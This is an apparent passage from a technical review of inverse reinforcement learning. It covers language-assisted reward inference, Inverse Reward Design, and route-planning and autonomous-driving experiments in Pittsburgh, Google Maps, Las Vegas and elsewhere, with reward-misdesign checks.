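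Other researchers bring in outside information. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) observes that a demonstration shows how to do a task but not what matters in it. In the paper, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. A path that curves around the laptop might mean that the user wants the mug away from the laptop, wants it close to the person, or prefers curved paths.

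The user therefore adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model uses it to mark which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward function if its output changes. In the lane example, the instruction "keep to the emptiest lane" would push the weight on "right lane" towards zero, which more driving on the source road could not do.

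In simulation, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that gives the instruction to the reward function as an extra input. Hwang and colleagues then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, covering 50 preferences. On preferences outside the training set, regret was 44.8% lower than with the earlier method, and 59.4% lower when a perfect list of relevant numbers replaced the one the language model produced.

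The language model made both kinds of error already described. With clear instructions, it never left out a relevant number, but about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant, so the inferred reward could still depend on some coincidences. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and it missed 9% of the relevant ones. Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path helped it guess what the user meant, and its guesses included the right reading about three times in four. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the numbers that were not marked as relevant. This worked badly with the language model's lists, because a wrongly deleted number can't be recovered.

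Objects that never appeared in training need a different approach. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and treats new objects as ones from training that serve the same aim. For example, a person might show a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A language model compares these demonstrations with paths that ignore the person's wishes and summarises the aim in a phrase such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the language model classes it as serving this aim, and the reward function scores it as if it were a paintbrush. The language model classes a toothbrush as a distraction, although its name and shape resemble a paintbrush's.

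They tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing, and counted how often the reward ranked the better of two robot paths higher. Their method improved on the next best by 20% on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on the other two. One competing method used the same language model without the summary of the aim, so the gain did not come just from the model's general knowledge.

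Picking the better of two paths is an easier test than planning with the reward, since a planner searches all possible paths and may find one that the reward wrongly favours. Behaviour also remains ambiguous. Keeping coffee away from a laptop fits both "avoid laptops" and "avoid liquids near electronics", and the language model picks the second because people usually mean that. If a user has an unusual aim, the method may still infer the usual one. It also doesn't yet abstain when the language model's confidence is low.

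### Planning around what nobody specified

All these methods still produce a single reward. The alternative is to track which weights the evidence doesn't determine and avoid relying on them. Levine and colleagues (2011) suggested doing this, but did not test it, with a "conservative" policy that avoids states whose predicted reward is very uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of this approach for rewards that a person writes down.

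In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests a reward on a training map that contains dirt, grass and the target. Later the robot meets lava, which the designer never thought about. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training map, and that this is all the written reward shows. Let μ̃ be the feature expectations that the written reward produces on the training map. The probability of true weights w is then

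P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior belief about the weights w, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. No policy can touch lava on the training map, so the lava entry of μ̃ is zero for every one of those rewards. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

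The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and scores each step with the set that gives it the lowest reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1, plus the lava weight if the step is on lava, and the sampled lava weights are −3, 0 and +3. A short path has 10 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour has 16 steps and no lava. With the average lava weight, zero, the short path scores −1 and the detour −1.6, so a robot that plans with the average drives through the lava. In the worst case, the short path scores −7 and the detour still scores −1.6, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

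Scoring by the worst case has a technical snag, because it depends on where one puts the zero. If one shifts the features so that some option always scores zero, the robot picks that option unless another is better under every sampled weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the average features of the training behaviour, so that in doubt the robot does something similar to what it did there. (Minimising the worst-case regret, as Lazzati and Metelli propose, avoids the snag, since regret already compares each policy with the best one under the same reward.)

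The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When both robots had a feature for lava but no information about that feature's weight, the cautious robot touched lava in fewer runs than the literal one.

Another test resembles the two-lane example. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but in the test some cells register as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree. On the jammed road, however, neither lane is both the right lane and the emptiest. The worst-case reward is zero in both lanes, so a cautious planner is still indifferent between them. Caution would help only if the car could take another road where the right lane is clear.

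A harder test had no lava feature. Each terrain type produced its own pattern of 50 noisy measurements, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as before, because many weightings of the 50 measurements fit the familiar terrain but assign different rewards to lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Labelling a lava cell as "target" discards much of the evidence that the cell is unusual.

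### What carries over to demonstrations

*Inverse Reward Design* uses a reward that someone wrote as evidence, rather than an expert's behaviour, but the mathematics is nearly the same. In one of the paper's two approximations, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the written reward, then runs ordinary maximum entropy IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. A learner with real demonstrations from a map without lava would be just as uncertain about lava, and could plan just as cautiously.

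The robot can calculate μ̃ exactly from a written reward, but two minutes of real driving give only a rough estimate of the driver's feature expectations. A learner relying on that estimate would be unsure about familiar things too, and scoring each step by the worst case could make it avoid much of the ordinary road.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. If the unknown cells in the example were gold worth 3 each instead of lava, the detour would lose 6.6. They expect asking the designer to be the better response to uncertainty.

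They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless some reward under consideration is close to the true one, so the residual matters here too. Caution about the weights protects a planner only if the new condition changes some feature. In the winter example, the car records a minute on ice as an ordinary minute, so every sampled set of weights gives the icy back road the same score as a dry one. If all of them penalise minutes equally on both roads, the cautious car takes the icy road as readily as the literal one.

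## Driving experiments on new roads and in new traffic

Nobody knows a real driver's true reward, so experiments on real roads have to measure something other than regret. The choice of measure strongly affects the conclusions.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

An early large experiment studied route choice rather than steering. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings of Pittsburgh taxis. In an extended abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey explain that each road segment has a negative reward, calculated as a weighted sum of features such as its road type and number of lanes.

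The method looks for weights under which the model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Many models can satisfy that, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the most entropy, which gives each route the probability

P(route) ∝ exp( −total cost of the route )

In this model, routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and a route whose total reward is 1 lower than another's is about 37% as likely. On a road map, where a given turn always leads to the same street, the model is the same as the entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1.

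In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested the model on held-out trips in three tasks: predicting the next turn, predicting the route to a known destination, and predicting the destination from the first part of a route.

A reward defined on road properties also applies to trips that nobody recorded. Suppose the fitted reward gives a penalty of 1 per kilometre on main roads and 2 on side streets. Even if no taxi in the data went from the hospital to the stadium, the planner can compare the routes between them. Six kilometres of main road give a penalty of 6 and four kilometres of side streets give 8, so it picks the main road. A copied policy would need a separate rule for every destination. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, the reward needs at most 3,000 numbers, while a policy that treats every segment as a possible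 destination needs three million.

Potential shaping does no harm here, because it never changes which route between two places is best, even if a road closes. The planner can still go wrong when features always coincide, for example if all the wide roads in Pittsburgh are also the fast ones.

### The same idea on a map of the world

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied this approach to a road network with 200 million states and 110 million recorded trips. The features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. The researchers tested the inferred reward on trips from dates they had not used for training. Worldwide, the planner's best route matched the driver's route exactly on 49.6% of these trips, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned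 penalties for things like U-turns.

Results from nine cities show where the gain came from.

| Reward used to plan driving routes | Exact matches |
| --- | --- |
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Neural network over road properties | 46.3% |
| A separate adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Network and separate adjustments together | 50.3% |

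The network alone achieves a little under half of the full improvement over the hand-tuned penalties. The rest depends on adjustments for individual segments, which can't help on roads outside the training data. Some of these adjustments have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a street as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the street anyway, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward. This improves routes in Nottingham, but the same reward shouldn't be applied to gated streets in general.

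The researchers trained a separate reward for each region and then tested it in other regions. Accuracy fell, which they took as a sign of local preferences and a reason not to train in one small area and deploy worldwide. This is the section's most direct test of re-using an inferred reward, and the result is discouraging. But local preferences are only one possible cause. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than local congestion or sensor errors.

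The Google Maps experiments did not test a policy copied directly from behaviour. The researchers ruled that out as too slow, because the system would have to run the policy at every step of every requested route. With a reward, the system can score each road segment once in advance and then use a fast shortest-path search.

### A learned score on the Las Vegas Strip

Driving in traffic also involves deciding how hard to brake and how closely to follow. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe their planner, DriveIRL, as the first learning-based planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. It works in three stages.

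1. Generate 50 to 150 possible paths along the planned route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. Discard any path that fails a safety rule. The car must be able to follow the path for one second, then brake firmly, and still keep 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes hard.
3. Score the remaining paths with a neural network and follow the one with the highest score.

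The network has about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs include the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit and how abruptly the acceleration changes. The training data were about 556 hours of skilled human driving in central Las Vegas, without lane changes. In each scene, training raises the probability of the path closest to what the human did, where

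P(path) = exp(score of the path) / (sum of exp(score) over all the paths)

The planner's safety depended on the engineers' rule about which behaviour to learn from and their choice of features, as well as on the human data. Before choosing the closest path, Phan-Minh and colleagues removed any that might lead to a collision. Skipping this step raised the collision rate in simulation from 0.001 to 0.036. Removing the time-to-collision feature raised it to 0.055.

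More recent work also combines human driving with explicit rules. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains the cost directly on collisions and leaving the road, as well as on the expert's behaviour. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits feature weights with the same kind of formula as DriveIRL, but prevents any weight from turning a cost into a bonus.

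On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL without its safety filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. These drives are too short to show that the filter helped, because at a rate of two such takeovers per 8.8 miles, a car would drive 6.9 miles without a takeover for undesired behaviour about a fifth of the time.

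### Closeness to a human path is not low regret

The simplest way to test a planner is to give it a recorded scene and measure how far its plan is from what the human driver did. This is an open-loop test, because the plan has no effect on the planner's next input. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan, and the planner makes its next decision from the resulting situation.

A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second looks nearly perfect in an open-loop test that resets the car each second. In a closed-loop test, without the resets, it is a metre off after ten seconds, perhaps in a position that no human driver in the data ever reached. Copied policies can also rely on shortcuts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several, including repeating the expert's previous action. This works well on recordings, because a stationary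 car usually stays still for the next tenth of a second, but a planner that relies on it may never start moving.

Even in closed-loop simulation, a planner's distance from the human path is a poor guide to its safety. Phan-Minh and colleagues compared DriveIRL with two simple planners in 3,000 ten-second simulations. One used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, and the other held a constant speed.

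| Planner | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 2.204 | 0.001 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 2.351 | 0.003 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.478 | 0.005 |
| Constant speed | 3.963 | 0.161 |

The constant-speed planner stays closer to the human path than the Intelligent Driver Model does, but its collision rate is 32 times as high. People drive at a nearly steady speed most of the time, and the distance from the human path is an average, so a few seconds of failing to brake hardly change it. Under any sensible reward, those seconds would account for most of the regret. A large distance can also be harmless, for example if the planner sets off from a traffic light two seconds later than the human did.

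Closed-loop tests differ in how the other cars behave. Phan-Minh and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the planner. If the planner drives more slowly than the human did, a replayed car may hit it from behind, where a real driver would have braked. nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving with its own simulator, supports both replayed and reactive traffic. According to *DriveZero* (2026), nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety, obeying the rules and comfort.

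The benchmark's designers chose what that score counts and how much, so it isn't regret either. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), replaying the human driver's path scores between 68.80 and 94.03, depending on the scenarios and the traffic mode, even though its distance from the human path is zero. The replay may lose some of those points because the car can't respond when other cars behave differently than they did in the recording. A planner can also score well by aiming at the benchmark itself. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports that one strong nuPlan planner ranks its options with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own measure.

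### Five hundred miles with safety drivers

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested *TreeIRL*, a successor to DriveIRL at the same company, Motional. They trained the scoring network on 1,360 hours of human driving and replaced the simple path generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of speed changes and explores the promising ones further. The search uses a hand-written reward with a heavy penalty for collisions. It passes 100 candidate paths to the scoring network, which selects the most human-like one.

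The study compared several planners in 7,051 nuPlan scenarios from Las Vegas, using replayed traffic, then tested four of them on public roads in the same city. During the road tests, a safety driver took over whenever the car seemed unsafe.

| Planner | Distance from human path (simulation) | Collisions per scenario (simulation) | Miles driven on roads | Miles per safety takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
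| Direct imitation | 3.86 m | 0.05 | None | – |
| DriveIRL | 3.53 m | 0.01 | 64.3 | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 3.56 m | 0.01 | 87.9 | 6.76 |
| Tree search alone | 3.82 m | 0.01 | 115.8 | 7.68 |
| TreeIRL | 3.75 m | 0.01 | 268.4 | 17.89 |

The direct imitator followed the human path about as closely as TreeIRL but had roughly five times as many collisions. DriveIRL followed the human path most closely but performed by far the worst on the road. In the main simulation, collision rates differed little among TreeIRL, the tree search alone, and DriveIRL with and without its filter. They differed more in a set of 134 difficult scenarios in which another car cuts in suddenly. DriveIRL without its filter had 0.34 collisions per scenario and the tree search alone had 0.31, compared with 0.19 for TreeIRL and 0.16 for DriveIRL with its filter.

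Adding the learned score to the tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers, from 7.68 to 17.89 miles. Both figures are based on about 15 takeovers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Replacing DriveIRL's path generator with the tree search increased the distance much more, from 1.43 to 17.89 miles. The inferred reward therefore seems useful for choosing among sensible paths, but generating sensible paths depends largely on a hand-written reward.

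Takeovers are partly a matter of judgement. Tomov and colleagues re-simulated them and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. All these tests also cover only speed control within a lane, so the planners never had to decide whether to change lanes.

### From German roads to Chinese and American ones

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, tested a larger change of location. They trained a policy with adversarial IRL, which takes its reward from a discriminator. The training data were drone recordings of 88,540 road users at eight locations, mostly in Germany. They then ran the trained policy on a different dataset, which covers 11 locations in Germany, China and the United States.

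Their method describes each vehicle and piece of road from its own point of view, so the network receives the same input for a junction wherever it is on the map. GraphAIRL, another adversarial IRL method, describes everything from the driver's point of view. The direct imitator uses the same network as their method, which makes the comparison between those two cleaner than most. The table gives results on the international collection for policies trained on it and for policies trained on the mostly German collection. The position error is the distance between simulated and real road users after ten seconds.

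| Method | Collisions, trained on the same collection | Collisions, trained mostly in Germany | Position error, trained on the same collection | Position error, trained mostly in Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct imitation | 13.98% | 19.69% | 10.28 m | 15.62 m |
| GraphAIRL with the new reward offset | 0.70% | 3.24% | 9.05 m | 14.44 m |
| Konstantinidis and colleagues' method | 0.38% | 0.51% | 8.34 m | 12.62 m |

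The policy stayed safe in the new places, but its position error grew by about half. The direct imitator trained in Germany crashed nearly 40 times as often as the competing model, though its position error was only moderately larger (15.62 metres against 12.62).

Konstantinidis and colleagues used the inferred reward only for training and then carried over the finished policy, so their result is not evidence that the reward transferred. Testing the reward itself would have required training a new policy on American roads with the German reward. Unlike the direct imitator, the policy had practised in a simulator and learned to recover from its own mistakes, which probably explains most of the gap between them. GraphAIRL's higher collision rate also suggests that the way the network represents the scene matters when the location changes.

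*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) comes close to that experiment. Policies from Singapore were trained further in simulations of Boston and Pittsburgh, with one reward function for all the cities and no local demonstrations, and did much better than without the extra training. This shows that re-training with a fixed reward can work in a new city, but because it was not an IRL study, it doesn't show that a reward inferred from drivers would be good enough.

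### A reward that favours crashing

Konstantinidis and colleagues also found that the inferred reward taught the policy to crash as soon as it could. The discriminator can usually distinguish simulated driving from real driving, so it gives a negative reward on average at each step. In their simulator, a drive ends when the car crashes or leaves the road. If each step earns −1 and the discount factor is 0.95, driving forever gives a total discounted reward of −20, while crashing immediately ends the penalties.

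The usual fix is to add a constant to the reward. With 5 added, each step earns 4 and driving on is worth 80. Earlier sections treated an added constant as harmless, which is true when every policy runs for the same number of steps. But when a crash can end the drive, the constant determines whether driving on earns more than crashing. A theorem that recovers the reward only "up to a constant" therefore leaves that comparison unsettled.

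Konstantinidis and colleagues adjusted the constant during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. Raising the target made the driving safer, but beyond a point it also made the driving less human-like. They picked the target that gave the best balance on validation data, so the strength of the incentive to stay on the road came partly from their tuning.

### Checking a reward against a parked car

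In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose a simple way to look for such problems. They compare three trips: one that arrives safely, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. People would rank safe arrival first, then parked, then crash. They add up the reward for each trip, without discounting, and check whether the totals have the same order.

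If they do, a further calculation gives the crash risk that the reward accepts. It finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

total for parked = p × (total for arriving) + (1 − p) × (total for crashing)

kilometres per crash = ( p/(1 − p) + 0.5 ) × length of the trip

The 0.5 accounts for the half-trip driven before the crash. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 for arriving, −40 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Then p is 0.8, and driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 45 kilometres. If driving should earn more only when the car crashes less than once every 500,000 kilometres, a trip that ends in a crash would have to earn about −500,000.

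Knox and colleagues applied both checks to nine published, hand-written reward functions for driving. Seven gave the crash a higher score than the parked car. The other two passed the ranking check but allowed far too much risk. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be rated acceptable.

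They suggest that the same checks can partly evaluate learned rewards, which otherwise have no obvious test when the true reward is unknown. None of the driving studies above reports applying these checks, but one can roughly work out what the results would be.

If an ordinary step earns r on average under a discriminator reward with a constant added, and a parked car earns nothing, then a trip of N steps earns rN and a trip that crashes halfway earns about rN/2. Crashing then scores higher than staying parked if r is positive and higher than arriving if r is negative, so no constant ranks arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. The steps just before the crash could correct this only if their penalties exceeded everything the car had earned up to then. With r = 4 and five steps per second, a ten-minute trip has earned 6,000 by the halfway point. A step that the discriminator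 rates 99.9% likely to be fake earns about −6.9, or −1.9 after adding 5, so it would take over 3,000 such steps before the crash to cancel those earnings. Such a reward may still work for training on ten-second scenes with heavy discounting, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether a trip is worth the risk.

The taxi model fails in a different way. It gives every road segment a negative reward, so its best plan is always to stay at home. The recordings contain only trips that drivers had already decided to make, so we can't infer from them how much arriving was worth.

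The check needs adapting for DriveIRL and TreeIRL, because their scores only rank paths within one scene. Adding 100 to every path's score in a scene leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one can't compare the score for staying parked in one street with the score for crashing in another, or calculate kilometres per crash. But one could place a stopped lorry ahead of the car and check that every path that hits it scores below every path that stops in time. One would have to switch off the safety filter first, since it removes dangerous paths before the network scores them.

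Skilled drivers rarely crash, so recordings contain almost no direct evidence of how bad a crash is. An inferred reward function may rank crashes last in familiar traffic only because they also involve unusual speeds or distances, which may not be true of crashes on an unfamiliar road.

### Which changes the road tests cover

| What was new in the test | Study | What the researchers re-used |
| --- | --- | --- |
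| Trips between other endpoints | Ziebart and colleagues; *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* | Reward |
| Other regions of the world | *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* | Reward, with lower accuracy |
| Other traffic in the same city | Phan-Minh and colleagues; Tomov and colleagues | Learned score, plus hand-written rules or search |
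| Other junctions and countries | Konstantinidis and colleagues | Policy |

The Las Vegas tests also moved the planners from simulation to real cars, whose brakes and steering respond with a delay. This change in dynamics was accidental, and the engineers chose different software to smooth each planner's path before the car followed it.

None of these studies deliberately changed the dynamics, for example by inferring a reward on dry roads and planning with it on ice, or by moving it from a car to a lorry. None added a kind of road user missing from the training data. Nor did any infer a reward for braking and following distance in one city and plan with it in another, although a 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, warns that inferred rewards may not transfer across road layouts or traffic densities. Answering Schlaginhaufen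 and Kamgarpour's question, whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a different car in another, would require changing both the car and the city in the same experiment.
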